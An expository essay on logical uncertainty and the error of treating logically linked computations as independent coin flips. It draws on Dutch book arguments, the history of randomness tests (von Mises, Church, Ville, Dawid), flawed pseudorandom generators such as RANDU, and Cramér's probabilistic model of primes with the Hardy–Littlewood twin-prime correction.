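# Treating logically linked computations as independent coin flips

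## What it means to treat linked computations as independent

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. The usual example is a program whose code the reasoner can read but nobody has run. The reasoner, human or machine, can still assign a probability to each possible output, as a gambler does with a coin. Problems arise when several programs have logically linked outputs, because a reasoner used to coins tends to treat each output as a separate flip.

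Two programs, A and B, compute the same distant digit of pi using different infinite series, and each returns "odd" or "even". Both methods are correct, and neither program has finished. Five of the ten possible digits are odd, so a reasoner reasonably gives "A returns odd" a probability of 0.5 and does the same for B. The mistake is to then multiply these probabilities as if the programs were two independent coins, which gives 0.25 for "both return odd" and 0.5 for "A and B disagree". Because both programs correctly compute the same digit, they can't disagree, so the correct probabilities are 0.5 for "both return odd" and 0 for "A and B disagree".

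A marginal probability is the probability of one claim taken alone, like the 0.5 for A, and a joint probability is the probability that several claims are all true. Two claims are independent for a given reasoner when their joint probability equals the product of their marginal probabilities, which means that learning whether one is true would not change the reasoner's probability for the other. Linked computations are those whose outputs logically constrain one another. "Spurious independence", a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, means treating linked computations as if learning one output gave no information about the other.

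### What the mistake costs

The error is easiest to see with bets. In *Logical Induction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner at 50% will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2020) gives the rule for buying, under which someone 70% confident of rain tomorrow should pay any sum below $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains.

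If a reasoner uses its probabilities as betting prices, inconsistent probabilities can expose it to a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds but together lose money whatever is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation. A bookie sells the agent a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the agent loses two cents either way.

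The reasoner with two programs does far worse. A bettor buys "both odd" for 0.25 and "both even" for 0.25. One of the two must be true, so the bettor always collects 1 after spending 0.50. The bettor doesn't need to know the digit, only that A and B compute the same one.

| Outcome | Price if A and B were coins | Price that respects the link |
|---|---|---|
| A odd, B odd | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A odd, B even | 0.25 | 0 |
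| A even, B odd | 0.25 | 0 |
| A even, B even | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The coin-flip probabilities add up to 1 and would be correct for two real coins. For the linked computations they are wrong, because they assign half of the total probability to outcomes that cannot occur.

With ten programs that all compute the parity of that one digit, multiplication gives "all ten return odd" a probability of 1/1024, when the correct figure is 1/2. This probability is too low by a factor of 512, and each additional program doubles that factor. The reasoner's expected number of "odd" answers, five, is still correct, but the spread is wrong. Multiplication puts nearly a quarter of the probability on a five-five split, which is impossible because the only possible counts are zero and ten.

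### Three failures that are easy to run together

One failure is to give different probabilities to provably equivalent sentences. If the reasoner prices "A returns odd" at 0.5 and "B returns odd" at 0.6, a bettor can buy the share on A, sell the reasoner the share on B, and keep 0.1 whatever the digit is. The reasoner who multiplies probabilities avoids this failure for the single claims, because it gives both 0.5, but not for compound claims. Given the link, "A returns odd" is true exactly when "both return odd" is true, yet the reasoner prices the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.25.

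The reasoner who multiplied also fails to update when one computation finishes. Suppose A returns "odd". A reasoner who had assigned the pair the correct joint probability would immediately raise the probability of B to 1. For the reasoner who multiplied, the probability of B given A is 0.25 divided by 0.5, so it stays at 0.5, and the bettor can buy "B returns odd" for half of what it is certain to pay. The two single claims have the same price, 0.5, until A finishes and its price rises to 1, so comparing the two prices before then would not reveal the error.

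The remaining failure concerns long runs of computations, and a bettor can profit from it without having proved anything. Suppose one program finishes each day, and the outputs alternate between odd and even because each program computes the opposite parity of the one before. A reasoner who prices both outcomes at 0.5 every day has the overall frequency right, but a bettor who buys "odd" and "even" on alternate days wins every time. This is not strictly a Dutch book, because a bettor who has merely noticed the alternation risks a loss if it breaks. But if the reasoner never changes the odds, the possible loss can stay small while the winnings grow without limit.

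### Right about each claim, wrong about the pair

A reasoner can assign the right probabilities to A and to B and still be badly wrong about A and B together, because the marginal probabilities don't determine the joint ones. Let q be the probability that both programs return "odd". If each marginal probability is 0.5, then both programs return "even" with probability q as well, and they disagree with probability 1 − 2q. Any q from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with those marginals. The value of q is 0.25 if the programs are independent, 0.5 if they share a digit, and 0 if they are built to return opposite answers.

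An ordinary track record of single predictions will not reveal the mistake either. Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration among the marks of good reasoning, meaning that about a share p of the claims a reasoner assigns probability p should turn out true. Suppose the reasoner assigns probabilities for a thousand pairs of programs like A and B, each pair working on its own distant digit. If the digits are as evenly spread as they appear to be, about 500 of the A programs and about 500 of the B programs return "odd", so the reasoner's predictions of 0.5 look well calibrated. The problem shows up only when the joint claims are scored, because "both odd" was given probability 0.25 but comes true about 500 times instead of 250.

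MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* distinguishes respecting logical relations between claims from learning frequencies, such as giving about 10% to "this far-off digit of pi is a 7". MIRI's researchers had worked out how to achieve each property alone, but found it difficult to achieve both at once. A method that assigns good probabilities to single outputs therefore doesn't necessarily assign the right probabilities to combinations of them.

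### A coin nobody has seen and a program nobody has run

Coins and programs also differ in the kind of uncertainty they involve. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known algorithm. Someone may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know everything about the set-up and still be unsure, because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and they haven't worked it out. More thinking would resolve the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. The second kind is logical uncertainty, which Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

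People usually call two things independent on physical grounds. If two devices are far apart and share no cause, an observer who has fully inspected both should learn nothing about one by watching the other. The essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to the same calculation. An observer who knows the complete starting state of each, but hasn't done the calculation, will still learn what the Venus calculator shows by looking at the one on Mars, even though no signal passes between them. The observer's expectations about both displays depend on the same unfinished reasoning, which wouldn't appear in a list of physical causes.

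Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for that unfinished reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on Dutch book arguments gives the standard axioms, one of which assigns probability 1 to every tautology, or in a stronger version to every logical truth. The stronger version is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a digit of pi. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a claim can never be less probable than something that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who follows the probability axioms exactly) must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician L. J. Savage complained that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing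 cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking later began a paper on the problem with that complaint.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) concludes that probability distributions which fully respect logic cannot represent uncertainty about the outputs of computations. Such distributions describe what a reasoner might know after thinking forever. At that point every claim about those outputs has probability 0 or 1, so multiplying the probabilities of linked claims always gives the right answer, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. Spurious independence is therefore possible only for a reasoner who has not finished thinking.

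Such a reasoner has to give some probability to things that are logically impossible. Even assigning 0.5 to "A returns odd" does this if A in fact returns even. The *Logical Uncertainty* tag page on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning, shows how this can go wrong. In logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so someone who assigns 0.5 to each parity of the googolth digit could argue that the wrong parity implies winning $1 billion, and then value a bet on the digit at $500 million.

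The objection to assigning 0.5 to "A and B disagree" is that we can rule out disagreement without computing the digit, just by noticing that both programs compute the same one. The fact that disagreement is impossible is not enough to make 0.5 wrong, since either "both odd" or "both even" is also impossible, and each deserves 0.5 until we compute the digit.

### Whether the reasoner could have known

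That observation is easy to make when somebody has described the programs in advance, as happened above. It may take a lot of work for someone given two long files of uncommented code. For two different distant digits of pi, no useful link is known, so multiplying the probabilities seems sensible. It is not obvious where along this range multiplying stops being a fair guess and becomes a mistake.

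Pettigrew, developing an idea of Hacking's, argues that which probabilities are rational for a person depends on which possibilities they have ruled out. He considers three sentences, the third of which is true exactly when at least one of the first two is. Someone who hasn't noticed this faces eight combinations of true and false, and any assignment of probabilities to the three sentences is coherent for them, even one that makes the third less likely than one of the first two. Once they notice the connection, they can rule out four of the combinations, and the ordinary constraints apply again. On this view, a reasoner who hasn't seen that A and B share a digit has not ruled out any of the four rows of the table and may give each a probability of 0.25, but those probabilities become irrational once the reasoner sees the link.

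One worry is that this excuses anyone who never bothers to look. Pettigrew replies that a person can be at fault for not reasoning when the expected gain from reasoning outweighs the effort. That seems right for simple cases, but the reasoner has to estimate the gain using the same probabilities that are in doubt. In the ten-program example, someone might offer to buy $1 tickets on "all odd" and "all even" from the reasoner at the multiplied price. The reasoner puts the chance that all ten agree at 1/512, so it values a check for agreement at about a fifth of a cent, when the check would in fact save it nearly a dollar.

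A reasoner can do better by allowing for a link it hasn't found. If there is a 1% chance that A and B must agree, and otherwise they behave like coins, the probability of "both odd" rises only from 0.25 to 0.2525. The possibility that A and B must differ may cancel that increase, so 0.25 can be a reasonable probability for two programs when the reasoner doesn't know how they are linked. With ten programs, a 1% chance that all must agree raises the probability of "all odd" from 1/1024 to about six times that figure. Multiplying many probabilities together therefore relies heavily on there being no link, and a reasoner who has merely failed to find one seldom has good reason to be that confident.

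Garrabrant and colleagues consider a program given the input 7, and the two claims that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. They argue that a reasoner who realises these claims can't both be true should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, well before it can run the program. They also point out that earlier proposals that relax the rules of probability until somebody proves a connection leave open what a reasoner should do while it only suspects the connection.

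The Dutch book test can't settle this as it stands. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed, and Garrabrant and colleagues discuss, that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. By that standard every reasoner with finite time fails, including one that has multiplied probabilities in good faith. One response, Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction criterion, counts only betting strategies that a computer can generate reasonably quickly, and a reasoner meets it if no such strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Another, the presumption of independence, keeps multiplication as an initial guess, and the question becomes when an argument should overturn it. Both responses require deciding how much a bettor may know or compute before the bettor's winnings count as evidence against the reasoner.

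## Betting systems as tests of a fixed chance, 1919 to 1992

In the 1920s and 1930s, mathematicians trying to define what makes a single sequence of coin tosses random were already arguing about how much a bettor may know. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises had proposed that random sequences, which he called collectives, should be the subject of probability theory, as lines and planes are the subject of geometry. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) gives his two requirements for a collective. The share of heads must approach some fixed number p as the tosses continue. It must also approach p in any infinite subsequence that a gambler picks out using a rule for deciding, before seeing each toss, whether to include it.

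Such a rule is called a place selection. It might include every toss whose number is prime, or every toss that follows a head. "Include the tosses that land heads" doesn't qualify, because nobody could apply it without knowing the result. Von Mises presented the requirement as a ban on gambling systems. If the chance of heads is p on every toss, a gambler gains nothing by choosing when to bet.

The endless sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, like the alternating program outputs described earlier, meets the first requirement but not the second. Its share of heads is 1/2, but a gambler who selects the odd-numbered tosses gets only heads.

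### Which rules count

Von Mises left open which rules a gambler may use. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church explained that if every mathematical function counts as a rule, no sequence is random unless p is 0 or 1. For any sequence of tosses, some function happens to list exactly the positions where heads fall, so it selects a subsequence made entirely of heads. The function is only a list of positions and doesn't use the results. No gambler could find it in advance, but the sequence fails the test because the function exists.

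Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested allowing only rules that look at a fixed number of preceding results, such as "bet after three tails". Bienvenu and colleagues report that von Mises rejected this because an algorithm can easily produce sequences that pass, and he did not think a predictable sequence could be random. Church mentions one such sequence, by D. G. Champernowne, which lists the whole numbers in order: 123456789101112... In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as it would by chance. A reasoner who gives each possible next digit a probability of one tenth will therefore pass any test that looks only at the last few digits, but will lose heavily to a bettor who recognizes the pattern.

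The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed limiting the selection rules to a countable set, meaning one whose members can be arranged in a single numbered list, and von Mises accepted this restriction. Any formal language has only countably many formulas, so it can express only countably many selection rules. Wald showed that for any countable set of rules, there are sequences that satisfy both of von Mises's requirements.

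He also gave a recipe for building one, which is short when the list is finite and p is 1/2. Before each toss, we note which rules on the list would include it. Among the tosses that share the same exact combination of rules, the first is heads, the second is tails, and so on alternately. Any rule on the list selects a mixture of these alternating series, so the share of heads among the tosses it selects is still 1/2.

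Suppose the list contains only "bet after a head". The recipe then gives heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, and so on. After a head, the next toss is heads half the time, so the rule gives no advantage. But each toss is the opposite of the one two places before it, so a gambler who looks two tosses back wins every time. The sequence is deterministic, yet it is pseudorandom relative to the one-rule list because no rule on that list picks out a part with a different frequency of heads. It would no longer be pseudorandom if the list also included a rule that looks two tosses back.

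Church proposed allowing every rule that an algorithm can carry out. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a system whose instructions nobody can compute. He also noted that no sequence produced by an algorithm can be random in his sense, since a gambler could run the same algorithm and bet only where it gives heads. The outputs of a computable series of programs that are all certain to finish therefore fail Church's test.

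This makes the test too demanding for logical uncertainty, because it penalizes the reasoner for missing any link that a bettor could find with unlimited time. Church also suggested studying a smaller class of rules, the primitive recursive functions (roughly, programs in which every loop has a limit set before it starts), and pointed out that an algorithm can construct sequences that pass the tests based on these rules. Later work on limited reasoners also restricts the tests, but by running time. One example is the Benford test, which judges a program's probabilities for mathematical sentences.

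### A gambler who can vary the stake

Jean Ville, a French doctoral student who had heard Wald present his ideas in Vienna, found that for any countable list of selection rules, some sequence passes them all while its share of heads approaches 1/2 only from above. In tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails keep overtaking each other forever, so the rules miss a regularity in this sequence. Bienvenu and colleagues explain the result using a sequence built by Wald's recipe, in which tails never get ahead because every alternating series starts with heads.

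Suppose heads never fall behind tails in a series of coin tosses, and their lead grows without limit but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the number of tosses. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 on heads at even odds every time always has $1 plus the current lead, and so never goes broke. If the lead reaches 1,000 after a million tosses, the share of heads is 0.5005 and still falling towards 1/2, but the gambler has $1,001.

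Ville therefore replaced the selection rule with the gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 unit and before each toss stakes any fraction of the current capital on heads or tails, at even odds and without borrowing. If m(x) is the capital after a run of results x, the even odds require that

m(x) = ½ m(x followed by heads) + ½ m(x followed by tails).

Ville called any such function a martingale. A sequence fails the test if the capital grows without bound. Ville proved that for every property with probability zero, there is a betting strategy whose capital grows without bound on every sequence with that property. A gambler who doesn't know which regularity to expect can divide the starting capital among many strategies, and the total grows without bound if the capital in any one of them does.

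If a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.5 to each toss in the alternating sequence and offers bets at those odds, a gambler who suspects the pattern can stake half of the current capital on each toss. Each correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.5, so after 20 correct guesses $1 has become 1.5^20, or about $3,325. Staking everything each time would earn far more, but a single break in the pattern would lose all the capital.

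| Result of 20 guesses | Gambler stakes half each time | Gambler stakes everything |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 right | $3,325 | $1,048,576 |
| 19 right, 1 wrong | $1,108 | $0 |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | $0.06 | $0 |

The gambler can never lose more than the original dollar, and the final capital measures the evidence against the reasoner's odds. If the tosses are independent with probability 0.5, any strategy of this kind has an average final capital of $1, so the chance of finishing with $3,325 or more is at most 1 in 3,325. A reasoner who sees the gambler reach that amount has good reason to stop offering the same odds, even without a proof that the pattern will continue.

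Ville's own account, written in 1955 and published in English as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), mentions an observation of Laplace's that had impressed him, about a coin with a small bias in an unknown direction. The translator, Glenn Shafer, gives an example in which the probability of heads is either 0.55 or 0.45, with both cases equally likely. Each flip alone has a 0.5 probability of heads, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.2525 instead of 0.25. A gambler who bets $1 on heads at even odds, then $2 on heads after a win and nothing after a loss, gains one cent on average. So someone who prices each flip correctly can still lose money by multiplying their probabilities to price the pair. Neither flip physically affects the other, but both depend on the same unknown bias, just as the outputs of two programs may depend on the same unknown digit.

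Ville's contemporaries were slow to take up the idea. Wald complained that critics who had attacked collectives for excluding some sequences were now attacking them for excluding too few. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory, and admitted that he did not understand the martingale part. Historians and philosophers still disagree about the objection. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) credits Ville with refuting the claim that collectives provide a foundation for probability. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends von Mises's theory as a physical theory and holds that Ville's objection is not a real problem.

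Ville's test is the stronger way to find out whether a reasoner's odds are wrong, whichever side one takes in that dispute about foundations. A gambler can turn any successful selection rule into a winning betting strategy by staking a small fraction of capital on the selected tosses and nothing on the rest, but some winning strategies don't correspond to any selection rule.

### Forecasts that change from day to day

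A reasoner's odds can change from day to day. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considered a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day, knowing all earlier forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. In Dawid's general version, which extends von Mises's place selections, a tester picks days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, including the forecasts themselves. The difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days should approach zero as the number of selected days grows.

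Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the usual laws, must be certain of passing every such test in the long run. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error (the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero, so the average error on the selected days must tend to zero. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it, but a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated.

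His paper also discusses a case very close to spurious independence. Someone estimates a long list of quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, giving for each a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The quantities seem unrelated, so the estimator treats them as independent. Then 80% of the true values turn out to be above the medians. If the estimates were independent, the probability that at least 80 of 100 true values would exceed their medians is less than one in a billion. J. M. Harrison had concluded in 1977 that the estimates are related because the same person made them, and a person who tends to guess low will do so across subjects. Studying the quantities themselves will therefore not reveal the relationship.

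Daily feedback does not remove the difficulty for a coherent forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives a median each day for the next day's temperature. By definition, the event "tomorrow is above my median" has probability 0.5 whatever has happened so far, so the forecaster must regard these events as independent coin flips. Even if 80% of the days come out above the median, the forecaster's own probabilities do not allow a correction. Dawid concluded that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent, but that a sensible person should do it anyway when the record is bad enough. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, was less worried, because coherence is only internal consistency and no finite run of results contradicts a claim about the limit.

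A forecaster who learns from experience may also miss a pattern. Dawid describes one who assumes independent trials with an unknown chance and so, after seeing r ones in n trials, gives the next trial a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one. On the alternating sequence this forecast settles at 0.5, which matches the overall frequency. If a tester selects only the trials that follow a one, the forecast is still about 0.5 but the outcome is always zero. The forecaster cannot learn the alternation because the model assumes that the trials are independent.

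Dawid doubted that any coherent system of forecasts could stay calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) proved him right in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He took any fixed forecasting rule and a function f that changes every probability into a different one. For example, f can add 0.5 to forecasts of 0.5 or less and replace any higher forecast x with 1 − x. In his construction, it rains with probability f(x) on each day when the forecast is x. With this f, it rains 80% of the time on days given a 30% chance of rain, and 40% of the time on days given a 60% chance. If the forecaster uses a value x infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days approaches f(x) rather than x.

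The philosopher Gordon Belot gives a much weaker standard, but no forecasting rule can meet it on every sequence either. The tester uses only two groups of days, those with a forecast of at least 0.5 and those with a lower forecast. An adversary who can work out the forecast in advance prevents the event on every day in the high group and makes it happen on every day in the low group.

If the reasoner is a deterministic program, the adversary can be a program too. It runs the reasoner, reads the forecast and outputs 0 if the forecast for 1 is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Its outputs form a computable sequence. A gambler who knows how the adversary works can stake half the current capital on the correct output at the reasoner's own odds. That bet never costs more than 50 cents per dollar of payout, so the gambler's capital grows by a factor of at least 1.5 every day. More computing power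 or a better learning method does not prevent this, because the same construction works against the improved program.

The construction requires the adversary to do all of the reasoner's computing first, so it doesn't rule out good forecasts for sequences that take less computing to generate than the reasoner can do. It also fails against a forecaster who chooses the forecast partly at random after the adversary has fixed the outcome. No deterministic reasoner can be calibrated on every sequence, but one might be calibrated on a suitably limited class of sequences and tests.

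The right forecast also depends on the information available. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that any two series of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the limit, on values that depend on the information the forecasters use. Someone who has computed a distant digit of pi should be certain whether it is even, while someone limited to quick calculations may be right to give it a 0.5 chance of being even.

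### Random numbers from a formula

Programmers, meanwhile, had a practical reason to treat computed numbers as independent. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by simulating chance events many times, and they usually take their "random" numbers from a deterministic formula. In the most common method of the 1960s, the computer multiplies the current whole number by a constant K, divides the result by another constant M and keeps the remainder as the next number. Each number determines the next, so anyone who treats them as independent draws assumes that this link will not affect the estimate.

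IBM's generator RANDU, which many programmers used in the 1960s and 1970s, shows how badly that assumption can fail. It starts from an odd number, multiplies by 65539 each time and keeps the remainder after division by 2^31. The multiplier is 2^16 + 3, so two steps of the generator give

x(k+2) = (2^16 + 3)² x(k) = (2^32 + 6 × 2^16 + 9) x(k), modulo 2^31.

The term 2^32 is a multiple of 2^31 and drops out. What remains, 6 × 2^16 + 9, equals 6 × (2^16 + 3) − 9, and (2^16 + 3) x(k) is just x(k+1). So

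x(k+2) = 6x(k+1) − 9x(k), modulo 2^31.

Users divide each number by 2^31 to get a fraction between 0 and 1, and the same relation holds for the fractions after adding or subtracting a whole number. If two successive fractions are both close to 0.1, then 6 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.1 is −0.3, and adding 1 shows that the next fraction must be close to 0.7. Someone who knows two successive fractions to three decimal places can predict the third to within 0.0075. Single fractions and successive pairs can both look evenly spread, but a reasoner who treats the three fractions in a triple as independent will offer bets on the third that someone using this formula can beat.

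Each three successive fractions u, v and w from RANDU give the coordinates of a point in a cube. The relation makes 9u − 6v + w a whole number, and because each fraction lies between 0 and 1, that number must lie between −6 and 10. This leaves 15 possible values, from −5 to 9, so every point lies on one of 15 parallel planes. A simulation that needs points throughout the cube will never sample the gaps between them.

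RANDU is an extreme case of a general defect. Marsaglia (1968), in *Random Numbers Fall Mainly in the Planes*, proved that for every generator of this multiplying type, the points formed from n successive fractions lie on at most (n! × M)^(1/n) parallel planes, or hyperplanes when n is greater than 3. The proof uses small whole numbers c₁ to cₙ that make c₁ + c₂K + ... + cₙK^(n−1) a multiple of M. Any such set gives a linear relation between n successive outputs, as 9, −6 and 1 do for RANDU, and a theorem of Minkowski's guarantees a set with values small enough to give the bound.

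When the modulus M is 2^32, the bound is 2,953 planes for triples and 41 hyperplanes for groups of ten. Marsaglia estimated that the same number of independent points in the cube would need about 100 million planes. RANDU's triples fall on only 15 planes, far fewer than the 2,344 that the bound allows for its modulus. Marsaglia emphasised that no choice of multiplier, modulus or starting value removes the defect, and he worried that it had been producing bad results unnoticed for 20 years.

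Newer generators avoided this structure, and many physicists trusted them until Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo simulations*, reported that some could still give wrong answers. They simulated the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of atoms whose spins point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. The model has an exact solution, so they could check their results against it instead of against another simulation.

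They used the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of spins at once. It picks an atom at random, adds each neighbour with the same spin with a fixed probability, and repeats this for each added atom until the cluster stops growing. At the model's critical temperature, where large-scale order breaks down, that probability is about 0.586. The algorithm uses a new random number for each decision to add a neighbour, so any link between the numbers can also link decisions within one cluster.

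Europhysics News (1993) reported that two of the newer generators gave significantly wrong results. One was a shift-register generator, which combines the bits of earlier numbers, in this case reaching back 250 places. The other used Marsaglia's subtract-with-carry method, which forms each number from the difference of two earlier ones. An old multiplicative congruential generator with known defects gave the right answers. So a generator's reputation was a poor guide to whether the hidden links between its numbers would matter in this calculation.

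Ferrenberg and colleagues suggested that the cause was correlation among the leading bits of the random numbers. In *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers* (1993), Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues ran extensive statistical, bit-level and visual tests on several generators, including the shift-register and congruential ones, and reported no evidence of such correlations. The simulation had in effect detected a dependence that a large set of standard tests missed, much as a gambler with the right strategy can win on a sequence that passes every selection rule on a list.

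In *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, Mertens and Bauke (2004) later traced the failures to the rule that produces each number from earlier ones. The rule has too little entropy, meaning that it leaves too little uncertainty about the next number. Ferrenberg and colleagues' 1992 advice did not depend on knowing this cause. They told researchers to test each algorithm together with the generator it will use, whatever tests the generator has already passed, and Science News repeated the advice in *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*.

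## Prime numbers modelled as coin flips, 1923 to the present

People who run simulations want computed numbers to behave like independent draws. Number theorists have often started instead with the prime numbers, a sequence that nobody thinks is random, and asked what it would look like if someone had chosen it by flipping coins.

By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln n whole numbers near a large number n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 13.8. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) describes how the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér used this fact in 1936 to define a random set. Each whole number n from 3 upwards gets its own independent coin flip, with probability 1/ln n of heads, and joins the set if the coin lands heads.

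Arithmetic can determine whether any given number is prime, and the primes fail Church's test for randomness because an algorithm can list them. The coin-flip model is useful when nobody has done the arithmetic, or when no finite amount of it would be enough. Someone looking for a 300-digit prime can expect to try several hundred numbers, since ln n is about 690 at that size. The model also has implications for the whole infinite sequence. With probability 1, the number of model primes up to x stays within roughly √x of the integral of 1/ln t. The same claim about the real primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved.

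Cramér also showed that the longest gaps in his random set grow like (ln x)², and suggested that something similar might hold for the primes. In tables of primes up to 10^18, the gap that comes closest to (ln x)² follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. Its length is 1,132, about 0.92 times (ln x)².

### Pairs that cannot exist

The model fails badly on consecutive numbers. It gives n and n + 1 a probability of 1/(ln n)² of both being prime. These probabilities add up to about 6,200 expected pairs for n below one million, and the total grows without limit, so the model predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1. The only actual pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

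Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this example to distinguish the chance of an unlucky run of flips from the chance of a link that nobody has noticed. The model's probabilities account only for the first, so a false conclusion can get a probability of 1.

Checking pairs of numbers isn't enough to rule out every impossible pattern of primes. Any two of n, n + 2 and n + 4 can both be prime, but all three can't be unless they are 3, 5 and 7, because one of them is always a multiple of 3. Cramér's model still predicts infinitely many of these triples.

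### The correction for twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 41 and 43. The model gives n and n + 2 the same probability of both being prime as n and n + 1, 1/(ln n)², which ignores how the divisibility of n affects the divisibility of n + 2. We can correct the estimate one small prime at a time, by comparing how often neither n nor n + 2 is divisible by that prime with how often neither of two unrelated numbers is.

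Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, so n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2. The coin-flip estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 2.

The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2, the probability is 1/3, because n must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, n is a multiple of 3, and if it is 1, n + 2 is. The correction factor is 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4.

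The same reasoning works for any larger prime p. Two of the p possible remainders are ruled out, so the correction is

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = p(p − 2) / (p − 1)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

| Prime | Both avoid multiples, if unrelated | Both avoid multiples, for n and n + 2 | Correction | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
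| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 100/121 | 9/11 | 99/100 | 1.354 |
| All primes | | | | 1.320 |

Multiplying the corrections for different primes is legitimate because remainders on division by different primes are independent. In any six consecutive numbers, for example, each combination of a remainder on division by 2 and a remainder on division by 3 occurs exactly once. The product of the corrections over all primes is 2C₂, where C₂ is the twin prime constant. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021) gives C₂ as about 0.6601618, so the corrected probability that n and n + 2 are both prime is about 1.32/(ln n)².

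For n and n + 1, the correction at p = 2 is zero, which makes the whole product zero and removes the impossible pairs. For n and n + 6, the correction at p = 3 is 3/2 instead of the 3/4 for twin primes, because n + 6 is a multiple of 3 only when n is. Pairs of primes that differ by 6 should therefore be about twice as common as twin primes.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this formula in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's model. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) describes a separate route to it through their circle method, a technique for counting whole-number solutions to equations. Hardy and Littlewood distrusted arguments from chance, and Banks and colleagues quote their remark that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

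They had a specific reason for this distrust. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it, so one might multiply the factors 1 − 1/p for all those primes to get the chance that n is prime. The result is about 1.12/ln n, which is 12% too high. Including the primes between √n and n should make no difference, but it halves the result. The multiplication fails because divisibility by different large primes is not independent among numbers of limited size. For example, no number below one million is a multiple of 101, 103 and 107 together, but multiplying gives that event a small positive chance. The twin-prime estimate avoids this problem by taking each number's chance of being prime, 1/ln n, from the prime number theorem and using the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on only to correct the product of the two chances.

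### The count below one million

| Method | Twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Independent coins, all with chance 1/ln(1,000,000) | 5,239 |
| Independent coins, each with its own chance 1/ln n | 6,247 |
| Each with its own chance, multiplied by 1.32 | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The corrected estimate is 1% too high, and the uncorrected one is 24% too low. If the pairs were independent random events with the corrected probabilities, the count would typically differ from the corrected estimate of 8,248 by about 90. The actual difference is 79. Computers have counted 808,675,888,577,436 twin prime pairs below 10^18, and the corrected estimate for that range is off by less than two parts in 100 million.

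This is strong evidence, but not proof, that no further link of any size affects the count. Nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

### Maier's theorem on short intervals

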